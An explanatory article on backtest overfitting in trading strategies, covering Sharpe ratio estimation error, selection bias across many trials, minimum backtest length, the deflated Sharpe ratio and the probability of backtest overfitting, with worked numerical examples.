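# Backtest overfitting and the gap between tested and live performance of trading strategies

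## What a backtest is and why live results can fall short

A trading strategy is a set of rules for buying and selling. A backtest simulates how those rules would have performed on historical data. A program steps through past prices, applies the rules at each step and adds up the profits and losses. Backtests are quick and cheap, so investors use them to decide which strategies to fund. The chosen strategies usually do worse in live trading than in the simulation. Part of that shortfall comes from backtest overfitting, which means choosing or tuning a strategy in a way that makes its simulated performance reflect chance patterns in the past data. The rest has other causes, and separating the causes is much harder than measuring the shortfall.

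### One rule from idea to real money

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) illustrates overfitting with a popular strategy called the moving-average crossover. A moving average is the mean of the last several closing prices, recalculated every day. The trader computes one average over the last m days and another over a longer window of n days, and owns the stock whenever the shorter average is above the longer one. The strategy assumes that trends persist, so a stock whose recent prices have climbed above its older ones is likely to keep rising. This assumption doesn't determine m and n, so traders usually choose them by backtesting many pairs and keeping the one that performed best.

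*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) backtested 7,846 trading rules, about a quarter of them moving-average rules on price, on daily closing values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1996. At each day's close, a rule gives a signal of 1 (own the index), 0 (stay out) or −1 (sell short, a bet that the index will fall). The backtest multiplies that signal by the index's return over the following day, and repeats this for some 27,000 days. The rule with the highest average return was one of the simplest, in effect a crossover with m = 1 and n = 5, which owns the index when today's close is above its five-day average and sells short when it is below. It earned 17.2% a year before trading costs, against 4.3% for holding the index.

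Each rule in such a search is a trial, whether or not anyone reports it. Data used to build or choose a strategy are in-sample, and data used for neither are out-of-sample. The 17.2% is an in-sample figure because the same century of prices was used to choose the rule and to calculate the figure.

The next stage is to test the final choice on a holdout, which is data that the developer sets aside during development and uses only for this test. Sullivan and colleagues had a natural holdout in the Dow prices from 1987 to 1996. An influential earlier study of 26 technical rules, by Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron, had used prices up to the end of 1986, so the next ten years had not shaped its results. The five-day rule, chosen on the data to 1986, earned 2.8% a year over those ten years. A rule with no predictive power would do at least that well about one time in three.

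The next stage after the holdout is paper trading, which means running the strategy on current market data with simulated orders and no real money. Sullivan and colleagues used only historical prices, but an investor who still liked the five-day rule in January 1997 could have paper traded it. Nobody can tune the rule to prices that don't exist yet. The software also has to produce its signal in time to act on it, which matters a lot for this rule because the backtest computes the signal from the closing price and then assumes a trade at that same price. A real trader could hardly do that. When Sullivan and colleagues made every rule wait one day before trading, the best of the 7,846 was a different, slower rule that earned only 7.8% a year.

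An investor trading real money pays fees, trades at whatever price others offer and may move that price with a large order. The five-day rule traded about 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have wiped out the whole 17.2%. Sullivan and colleagues thought actual costs were probably above that level early in the century and below it by the end. Live performance means results after a strategy's launch date, even for products whose published record is an index with no money behind it.

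Few studies follow the same strategies from backtest through paper trading to live trading. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did so in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, starting with 32 AI methods for trading cryptocurrencies. They trained the methods on prices from 2021 to 2023, chose the settings on 2024 data and held out 2025 for the reported backtest. Fourteen methods went on to paper trading between June and September 2026, and four of those traded real money for the last four weeks. The median return of the four was −0.56%, while Bitcoin gained 11.63%.

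### The Sharpe ratio and its error

Raw returns are a poor way to compare strategies, since anyone can raise them by taking more risk. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. With mean excess return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ per period, and $q$ periods in a year, the annualised ratio is

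$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Nobody observes the true $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A backtest only estimates them, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived how far off the resulting ratio is likely to be. For a strategy with no edge, meaning a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the answer takes two lines. The average of $n$ independent returns has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the per-period ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Annualising multiplies this by $\sqrt{q}$, and since $n$ is $q$ times the number of years $y$,

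$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}.$$

Five years of data therefore give an error of about 0.45. The formula no longer contains the number of returns per year, so only more years of data make the estimate more precise, and switching from monthly to daily prices does not help. A true ratio above zero changes the error little. In the fuller formula that Bailey and colleagues take from Lo, the variance is $(1 + SR^2/2q)/y$, and for daily data and a Sharpe ratio of 1 the extra term raises the variance by about 0.2%.

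The same algebra ties the Sharpe ratio to the t-statistic, the standard measure of how many standard errors an average lies from zero:

$$t = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma} = SR \times \sqrt{y}.$$

Researchers conventionally want a t-statistic of about 2 before they take a single result seriously. The table gives the Sharpe ratio needed to reach that threshold.

| Years of data | Standard error with no edge | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
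|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

These errors are large relative to the Sharpe ratios being estimated. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, puts the usual length of a backtest at between one and ten years and does not expect true Sharpe ratios much above 2.5. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5, which many investors would be glad to own, needs 16 years of data before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. A single worthless strategy, not selected from a larger group, has about a one in twenty chance of showing a ratio above 0.74 in a five-year backtest. The best of many worthless strategies will usually look better still. Short live records give even less precise estimates. The real-money stage of Yu and colleagues' experiment lasted four weeks, which gives a standard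 error of about 3.5, so the losses there are very weak evidence about any one method.

All of this assumes that returns are independent and come from a single unchanging, roughly normal distribution. Real returns often violate those assumptions, and Lo warned that even the routine practice of annualizing a monthly Sharpe ratio by multiplying it by √12 is not valid in general. The $1/\sqrt{y}$ rule is best used as a quick check on whether a Sharpe ratio deserves attention.

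### Six causes of a shortfall

Noise alone would make live results sometimes better and sometimes worse than the backtest. If they are systematically worse, something must be raising the backtest result or lowering the live one.

When a developer tests many strategies and keeps the one with the highest backtest score, that score tends to be inflated by luck that does not carry over to live trading. Sullivan and colleagues retell the story of David Leinweber, an investment manager who searched a United Nations data disc and found that the best historical predictor of the American stock market was butter production in Bangladesh.

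A backtest has look-ahead when it uses information that was not available at the time of the simulated decision. According to *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the investment adviser F-Squared applied its buy and sell signals, which came mostly from moving averages, one week too early in a backtest covering 2001 to 2008. It therefore advertised that $100,000 would have grown to $235,000, when the figure with correct timing was $138,000. The same amount in the S&P 500 index would have grown to $128,000, so the error accounted for nearly all of the strategy's apparent advantage over the index.

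Survivorship bias occurs when the price history leaves out companies that failed or dropped out of an index. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, found that a portfolio of the 252 stocks now in an Indian small-company index returned 26.17% a year in a backtest from 2016 to 2025, compared with 21.23% for all 1,437 stocks that had belonged to it at some point. The exact difference is uncertain because Ranse had to reconstruct past membership from trading values. The higher return for current members is expected, because a backtest that uses today's list selects companies that did well enough to remain, which nobody could have known in 2016.

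Understating trading costs makes any strategy that trades often look better than it is. *The predictive ability of technical trading rules* (Rink, 2023) tested 6,406 technical rules in 23 developed stock markets. In 13 of those markets, at least one rule beat buying and holding when trading was free, but this fell to 5 markets when each trade cost 0.20%.

A change in market conditions can hurt or help a strategy even if its backtest was done properly. Six of the methods that Yu and colleagues tested in paper trading had lost money in the 2025 backtest, when Bitcoin fell, and all six made money in the summer of 2026, when it rose by 30%.

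Competitors who trade the same pattern make it less profitable. If enough of them buy the moment a price crosses its average, their orders push the price up, and a trader who acts on the same signal slightly later pays more and has less left to gain.

Strictly speaking, only selection among trials is overfitting. Look-ahead, survivorship and understated costs are faults in the simulation, and they would mislead even a developer who tested one strategy once and never adjusted it. Changing markets and competition can hurt live results even when the backtest is sound, because a real pattern can stop. These problems need different remedies. Discounting the best score for the number of trials doesn't correct a signal dated a week early, and cleaning the data doesn't reduce competition.

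The causes also make one another worse. A search for the highest score favours the candidates that gain most from a flaw in the simulation. This probably happened with the Dow rules. When the backtest allowed trades at the same close that produced the signal, the best-scoring rules used averages of two to five days. With a one-day delay, the best-scoring rules used averages as long as 75 days.

Sullivan and colleagues tested whether luck in the search could explain the five-day rule's 17.2% return, using a method that allows for all 7,846 rules at once, and the century-long result survived easily. To explain the later fall to 2.8%, they considered that the ten later years might be unrepresentative, or that traders over the decades might have discarded many more rules than the study included. They gave more weight to a third possibility, that cheaper and busier trading had removed a pattern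 that once existed. Fang, Jacobsen and Qin (2014), in *Predictability of the simple technical trading rules*, found no predictive power from 1987 to 2011 in the rules that had worked best for Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron. They concluded that the market had probably not become more efficient and that the original result was probably a product of bias. Rink's evidence favours the explanation that trading removed a real pattern. Across 41 countries, technical rules did best in the earliest periods and had almost stopped working in developed markets after 2002, which fits a slow process of learning and competition. The one-day delay suggests that traders could never have earned some of the 17.2%. These explanations can all be partly right, and the size of the drop is not enough to distinguish between them.

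A measured gap alone therefore does not show how overfitted a strategy is. An overfitted strategy can show no gap if the market turns in its favour after launch. Better study designs narrow down the possible causes. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) measures the fall in performance after launch, then adjusts it for how similar strategies did. Yu and colleagues reran their backtests over the same dates as their paper trading, so that any difference between the two came from execution rather than the market. The best of their 32 methods in 2025, a neural network, returned 71.70% in that year's backtest. Over the summer of 2026, it lost 15.88% in a backtest and 8.79% in paper trading over the same days. Poor execution did not cause the loss, since paper trading did better than the backtest. A change in the market and luck in the 2025 ranking both remain possible explanations.

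Developers of AI agents (systems built on a language model that take actions as well as produce text) face a similar choice. When they approve an agent on its test results, they too are relying on a simulated record, often after choosing among several versions. They also need to ask how far the agent's behaviour with real users, money or permissions will fall short of that record, and for which of these reasons.

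## How choosing the best of many backtests inflates its score

Suppose a developer backtests N strategies with no edge and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. Every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, so the winner's score is entirely luck. Bailey and colleagues (2014) calculated how large that score will be on average. For independent strategies, this average depends only on N and the number of years of data.

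### The luckiest of N worthless strategies

Over y years of data, the measured ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. Multiplying each ratio by $\sqrt{y}$ therefore turns the N scores into N draws from a standard normal distribution. We then need to find the average value of the largest draw.

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one draw falls below x. If the N draws are independent, the largest falls below x with probability $\Phi(x)^N$, because all N must fall below x.

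On average, one draw in N exceeds the level $a = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$, which is 2.33 for N = 100. The largest draw stays below $a$ with probability $(1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 37%, so the best score is usually above $a$. A second level, $b = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne))$ with $e \approx 2.718$, is higher. For N = 100 it is 2.68, and the largest draw stays below it about 69% of the time.

These two levels are enough to fix the whole distribution. As N grows, the distribution of the largest draw approaches a known shape, the Gumbel distribution, which places 37% of its probability below its location and 69% below a point one scale unit higher. So a is the location and b − a is the scale. The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies $\gamma \approx 0.577$ scale units above its location, which gives

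$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx a + \gamma(b-a).$$

For 100 trials, the approximation gives 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53. It assumes many trials but is close even for 10, where it gives 1.57 and the exact value is 1.54.

| Trials | Expected best score, in standard errors | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data | Years of data needed to bring the expected best down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
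| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The expected best score grows slowly with the number of trials, $N$, and never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard errors. Going from 10 trials to 1,000 about doubles it, so most of the inflation comes from the early trials. A large $N$ is also easy to reach. A strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and the best of 128 worthless versions has an expected score of about 2.6 standard errors.

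### The minimum backtest length

The last column of the table is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. The expected best Sharpe ratio from luck alone is $E[\max_N]/\sqrt{y}$. Setting this equal to a target ratio and solving for y gives

$$y_{\min} = \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{\text{target Sharpe ratio}}\right)^2.$$

Their main example has a target ratio of 1 and 45 trials. The expected maximum is 2.236, which squares to 5, so five years of data are just enough to keep the expected best ratio down to 1. With two years of data, the limit is seven trials. Halving the target quadruples the data required, so a target of 0.5 needs 20 years for the same 45 trials.

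Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who runs more than 45 trials on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1. That overstates their result, which concerns an average. The probability that at least one of 45 independent worthless strategies reaches 1 is $1 - \Phi(2.236)^{45}$, or about 44%, and raising it to 95% takes about 235 trials. A backtest of exactly the minimum length also leaves no safety margin. An average search through worthless strategies would produce a ratio of 1 at that length, so finding one is no evidence of an edge. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length a necessary but not sufficient condition.

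### When some strategies do have an edge

Bailey and colleagues suspect that most backtests that clearly beat the market combine a valid insight with some overfitting. If so, part of the best backtest's score should carry over to live trading, and it is useful to estimate how much.

The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates from data. Suppose that true Sharpe ratios vary across a developer's strategies with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, and that each backtest covers five years, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. A measured ratio is the true ratio plus the noise. Because the two are independent, their variances add up to 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29. True differences between strategies account for 0.09 of that 0.29, or 31%. If both parts follow normal distributions, the same fraction converts a measured ratio into the best guess of the true one:

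$$E[\text{true} \mid \text{measured}] = \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 1/y} \times \text{measured} \approx 0.31 \times \text{measured}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. A strategy with a measured ratio of 1 has an expected true ratio of 0.31, so an investor should expect to lose more than two thirds of the score even if the market never changes and trading costs nothing. With 20 years of data, the noise would be half as large, and the investor could expect to keep about 64% of the score.

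In the same illustration, the best of 100 independent strategies has an expected measured ratio of 1.36 and an expected true ratio of 0.42. The average strategy has a true ratio of zero, so the search does help. Extending it to 1,000 strategies raises the expected measured ratio to 1.75 and the expected true ratio to 0.54. More searching still finds slightly better strategies, but the measured ratio rises about three times as fast as the true ratio.

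It might seem natural to subtract the expected maximum from the winner's score. In the illustration that leaves 1.36 − 1.13 = 0.23, well short of 0.42, because the subtraction treats every strategy as worthless. Pav found the same over-correction in simulations with normally distributed true ratios. His preferred alternative, the James–Stein estimator, needs no prior guess about how much true ratios vary. It calculates how much the N measured ratios would differ through noise alone, compares this with how much they do differ, and moves the winner's score towards the average of all the trials by the corresponding fraction:

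$$\text{fraction kept} = 1 - \frac{(N-2)/y}{\sum_i (SR_i - \overline{SR})^2},$$

or zero if this is negative. With normally distributed true ratios, the estimator had almost no bias and the smallest typical error of all the methods tested. It did less well when the true ratios took only two widely separated values.

Pav also simulated an investor trying to identify the best strategy when several developers each present their own best one. Across 60,000 simulated searches of different sizes and lengths, the raw ratio of the winning strategy had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with its true ratio, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Subtracting the expected maximum raised the correlation to 0.62, and the James–Stein estimator raised it to 0.76. The raw ratio does badly partly because short backtests and large searches both increase it without making the strategy better.

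The same effect occurs outside finance, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of that paper's figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. In an extreme case from Pav's simulations, one strategy among 100 has a large edge and the other 99 lose money. The good strategy is nearly always selected because of its edge, and its raw score needs almost no correction.

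### Why correlated trials count for fewer

The formula for the expected maximum assumes independent trials, but the trials in a real search are rarely independent. A moving-average rule with windows of 50 and 200 days holds the same position on almost every day as one with windows of 51 and 200 days. If one scores well by luck, so does the other, and testing both gives the developer hardly more than one chance at a high score.

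Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, explains the effect with a result called Slepian's lemma. If the means and variances of a set of normal variables stay fixed, raising the correlations between them makes a high maximum less likely. A simple case shows by how much. Let every pair of trials have the same correlation ρ, and split each score into a shared part and a private part:

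$$z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i.$$

The shared luck c raises or lowers all the trials equally, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest, and its average is zero. The expected best score therefore depends only on the luck specific to each trial, and it is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent trials. For 100 trials with a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.53 to 1.79, about what 16 independent trials would give, so the effective number of trials is about 16. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.80, and the effective number is about three.

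An experiment by Bailey and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the reduction can be. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss that triggers a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search put the probability of a true ratio below zero at under 1%. The expected best ratio from 8,800 independent trials on four years of data is about 1.9, while 1.27 is typical of only about 100 trials. One random price series can't determine the number precisely, but the overlapping rules were clearly equivalent to far fewer than 8,800 independent trials.

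Ignoring correlation can therefore lead an investor to discount a score too heavily. *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* (2021) tested 200 technical rules on the S&P 500 from 2009 to 2013, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.20. Standard corrections that treat the rules as independent removed between 98% and 100% of that ratio, while a simulation that used the actual correlations removed 61%. The average correlation between two rules was only 0.23, which on its own would lower the expected maximum by about 12%, so clusters of nearly identical rules probably explain much of the difference. Such clusters also make the average correlation a poor basis for estimating the effective number of independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many independent patterns account for most of the variation in the trials' returns.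 The encyclopedia article *Deflated Sharpe ratio* describes another method, which is to record the returns of every backtest, group similar ones and count the groups.

High correlation between strategies removes selection bias but leaves the noise. When Pav raised the correlation towards 1, the winner's raw Sharpe ratio became unbiased, because the strategy with the highest measured ratio was almost always the one with the highest true ratio. Luck still moves all their measured ratios together, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 over five years. A developer who turns to moving averages because every version did well has selected on that shared luck, so the trials that matter are the families of strategies the developer considered.

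### Whether the winner should be expected to lose money

In the cases so far, the winner's luck ends and its expected performance falls back to its true ratio, which for a worthless strategy is zero before costs. Bailey and colleagues go further and argue that when a strategy's performance has memory, "good backtest performance is an indicator of negative future results." Two simulations support this claim, but both depend on strong assumptions.

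For comparison, they first generated 1,000 random paths without any memory and split each into an in-sample half and an out-of-sample half. The path that did best in the first half did no better or worse than average in the second. They then shifted every path so that its average return over both halves together was exactly zero. For equal halves, this forces

$$\text{average}_{\text{out}} = -\,\text{average}_{\text{in}},$$

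and the path that gained most in the first half must lose most in the second. The mathematics is correct, but a live market has no such constraint. Nothing adjusts next year's returns so that they cancel this year's.

The constraint does appear when a researcher repeatedly divides one finished sample. *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* showed this by resetting the average returns of its 200 rules to nearly zero over the full period and splitting the period in many ways. The in-sample winner tended to come last on the remaining data, purely because of the test's design. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe the same problem in machine learning. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a model on all cases but one and tests it on the one left out. Removing a high value lowers the average of the rest,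 so a model that predicts close to that average guesses too low when the answer is high. A negative relation between in-sample and out-of-sample scores can therefore come from the way a researcher split the data. Researchers estimate the probability of backtest overfitting from splits of this kind, so the problem affects that measure too.

In the second simulation, Bailey and colleagues assumed that performance follows a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends partly on the one before:

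$$m_t = (1-\varphi)\mu + \varphi\, m_{t-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_t.$$

When φ is between 0 and 1, the process drifts back towards μ after every disturbance. When φ is 0.995, half of any deviation disappears after about 138 observations. The in-sample winner ends the first half far above μ, so it is expected to fall from then on.

The paper's conclusion depends on m being the strategy's accumulated profit. The model assumes that this total returns to a fixed level, so past gains are lost. Bailey and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to serial correlation in the performance of most hedge fund strategies, but serial correlation normally refers to returns. If the process describes returns instead, and the average return is zero, the expected return h periods after the last one, r, is $\varphi^h r$, which soon fades to nothing. If φ is positive, a strategy that ended its backtest with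 a gain has slightly positive expected returns for a while. If φ is negative, its total expected loss over all later periods is less than half of that last gain. Neither case produces the lasting losses that the paper describes.

The argument does apply to a strategy whose accumulated profit tends to reverse. For example, an investor might own one bond and sell short a similar one, when the gap between their prices always returns to its usual size. A period in which the gap moved in the investor's favour will produce an excellent backtest, but the investor will then lose that profit as the gap returns to normal. Crowded trades can behave similarly if investors push a price up as they arrive and down as they leave. The argument is harder to accept as a general claim about markets, because if the best backtests usually led to losses before costs, anyone could profit by taking the opposite side.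 The paper assumes this kind of memory and doesn't measure how common it is.

A loss after a good backtest is weak evidence that a strategy's gains tend to reverse. *Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) presents a rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the random prices used to choose it and −0.18 on new ones. Each price change was independent of earlier ones, so the negative ratio was due to chance. Trading costs are a more ordinary reason to expect losses from a strategy with no edge.

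### The missing number of trials

The theorem gives the amount that luck adds to the best score for a known number of independent trials. It can't be used to find how many trials a researcher actually ran, and a backtest is hard to interpret without that number. Bailey and colleagues compare the situation to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 102,400 people, telling half that prices will rise and the other half that they will fall. Each month, the manager repeats this with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, 100 people have received ten correct forecasts in a row, and their emails don't show that the other 102,300 people received a wrong one.

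According to Bailey and colleagues, researchers almost never report the number of trials. Ordinary procedures inside investment firms can hide it too. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) describes how a firm's investment committee sets a minimum Sharpe ratio and researchers present only the strategies that clear it, so the committee may never see the failures. Bailey and colleagues strongly suspect that overfitting is a large part of why systematic hedge funds disappoint their investors, but they can't use their theorem to measure its effect because the theorem requires the number of trials. Corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio require it too.

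*MadEvolve* (2026) is an exception because software ran the search and kept a log. Language models repeatedly rewrote the code of a Bitcoin trading strategy, and a program backtested each version on prices from 2024. Five searches produced 4,559 versions. One search tested 743 versions and raised the Sharpe ratio from 4.81 to 8.85. *MadEvolve* dismisses luck because the winner's profit was 103 standard deviations above that of the original strategy. However, that standard deviation is the original strategy's, and the winner traded almost 15 times as much, so larger trades account for much of the difference.

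The Sharpe ratio avoids this problem. Its standard error on one year of data is about 1, so the best of 743 independent versions that were no better than the original would be expected to score about 3.2 above it by luck. The actual gain was 4.04. Since each version was a modification of earlier ones, the effective number of trials was smaller, and luck probably contributed less than 3.2. On 2025 prices, which the search had not used, the winner's ratio was 5.65 and the original's was 3.82, so a bit less than half of the gain remained. The search therefore probably improved the simulated strategy, but the evidence is much weaker than 103 standard deviations suggests.

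Even with a complete log, it can be unclear what counts as a trial. *MadEvolve* also reports 240 trials to tune parameters and a separate search with the coding agent Claude Code, which proposed 200 changes. That search raised profit on the 2025 data by 627%, while a repeat with slightly different instructions raised it by 44%. A reader who picks out the 627% result is choosing between whole searches, so each search also counts as a trial.

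## Statistical corrections for the number of strategies tried

The best of 100 worthless strategies, backtested over five years, has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.13. A developer whose best strategy scored 1.6 has beaten that average, but the best of 100 worthless strategies often beats it too, by luck, and five years of data leave the 1.6 uncertain by almost half a point. Several statistical tests account for both facts. They require different records of the strategies tried, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same strategy.

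### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. It estimates the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen benchmark, $SR^*$:

$$PSR(SR^*) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR^*}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(\gamma_4 - 1)\,\widehat{SR}^2 - \gamma_3\,\widehat{SR}}{T-1}.$$

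$\widehat{SR}$ is the measured ratio per period, so daily returns give a daily ratio, not an annualised one. T is the number of returns. The formula subtracts the benchmark from the measured ratio and divides the difference by s, the standard error of the measured ratio. Φ converts that number of standard errors into a probability.

The numerator of $s^2$ adjusts the standard error for returns that are not normally distributed. Skewness, $\gamma_3$, is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. Kurtosis, $\gamma_4$, measures how often extreme returns occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness makes a good score less reliable, because a single crash lowers the average return and raises the standard deviation. A backtest that happens to miss the crash therefore overstates the average return and understates the standard deviation.

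Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, kept this formula and set the benchmark at the score that luck would be expected to reach:

$$DSR = PSR(SR_0), \qquad SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\; E[\max\nolimits_N].$$

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, and $E[\max_N]$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 2.53 for 100 trials. Investors usually want a result of at least 95%.

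Take a strategy with 1,250 daily returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6, skewness of −1 and kurtosis of 7. With 250 trading days in a year, its daily ratio is 1.6/√250 = 0.101. The numerator of $s^2$ is 1 + 0.015 + 0.101 = 1.117, and dividing by 1,249 and taking the square root gives s = 0.0299. Tested alone against a benchmark of zero, the strategy scores

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1012}{0.0299}\right) = \Phi(3.38) > 99.9\%.$$

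Now suppose it was the best of 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.45. The luck threshold is 0.45 × 2.53 = 1.14 a year, or 0.072 a day, and

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1012 - 0.0720}{0.0299}\right) = \Phi(0.98) \approx 84\%.$$

The strategy fails. Nearly all of the drop comes from the number of trials, since normally distributed returns would have given 85%.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials. The last column gives a simpler figure, the chance that the best of N independent worthless strategies would score 1.6 or more.

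| Trials | Luck threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Chance that luck alone reaches 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 99.9% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 97% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1.14 | 84% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 61% | 16% |

At 100 trials, the two columns support different conclusions. The deflated Sharpe ratio is well below 95%, yet a search through worthless strategies would produce a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 less than once in 50 attempts. The deflated Sharpe ratio drops below 95% after about 17 trials, while the chance in the last column doesn't reach 5% until there are nearly 300.

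The reason is that the 2014 formula subtracts the average best Sharpe ratio that luck would produce, then divides by the full standard error of a single ratio, about 0.45 in annual terms. The best of 100 ratios varies much less, with a standard deviation of only about 0.19. To reach 95% in this example, the winner would need a ratio of 1.93, which 100 worthless strategies would produce about once in a thousand searches. That is far stricter than the 5% error rate that "95%" suggests. This standard makes sense for an investor who wants evidence that the true ratio is above 1.14, but a strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would also be well worth owning.

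In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) revised this whole group of tests. In skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a software implementation of their work, the formula for the new deflated ratio divides by the standard deviation of the best score. With this change, 1.6 in the example is about 2.4 standard deviations above the threshold, and the deflated Sharpe ratio rises from 84% to about 99%. Anyone reading a published deflated Sharpe ratio therefore needs to know which version produced it.

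The revision also covers returns that depend on earlier returns. If the correlation between consecutive returns is ρ, the standard error for a strategy with no edge is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$, a 22% increase when ρ is 0.2. skills.sh gives the example of a hedge fund with 24 monthly returns, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.456, a ρ of 0.2 and severe negative skewness. The standard error of the fund's Sharpe ratio is 0.379, compared with 0.214 under the usual assumptions. Its probabilistic Sharpe ratio is still 97% because the revised test uses the smaller standard error of a fund with no edge.

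That 97% is not the chance that the fund has an edge. If only one fund in ten has an edge, and those funds have a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is still a 36% chance that this fund has none. López de Prado and colleagues list mistaking such a figure for the chance of an edge among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios.

Even the revised standard error can fail. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) studies returns in which calm and turbulent periods each tend to persist. It shows that the normal approximation, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, holds only if averages of squared returns also converge at that rate, which very heavy tails can prevent.

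### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a different approach, called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which repeats the selection many times on parts of the data and avoids formulas for the distribution of returns. It needs the full series of profits and losses from every trial, in a table with one row per day and one column per trial.

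The developer cuts the rows into an even number S of equal blocks, and then takes every possible way of choosing half of them. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways. In each split, the chosen blocks serve as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data. The developer finds the trial with the best in-sample score and gives it a rank r among all N trials on the other half, where 1 is the worst and N the best. The relative rank and its logit are

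$$\omega = \frac{r}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

The logit is zero at the median, positive above it and negative below. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the logit is negative.

Here is a made-up example with four strategies and four blocks. The score is the total return in per cent, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
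|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | −1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Four blocks allow six splits.

| In-sample | Winner | Out-of-sample | Winner's rank | Relative rank | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | W | C, D | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| A, C | X | B, D | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| A, D | W | B, C | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| B, C | X | A, D | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
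| B, D | X | A, C | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| C, D | Z | A, B | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

Three of the six logits are negative, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 50%. On the full data the developer would choose X, which earned 11% in total. X finished above the median in every split that it won, and the negative logits all come from splits that W or Z won. The 50% measures how reliable the selection is with half the data, and is little evidence about X itself. Bailey and colleagues therefore advise estimating the probability with twice as much data as the developer would use to choose a strategy.

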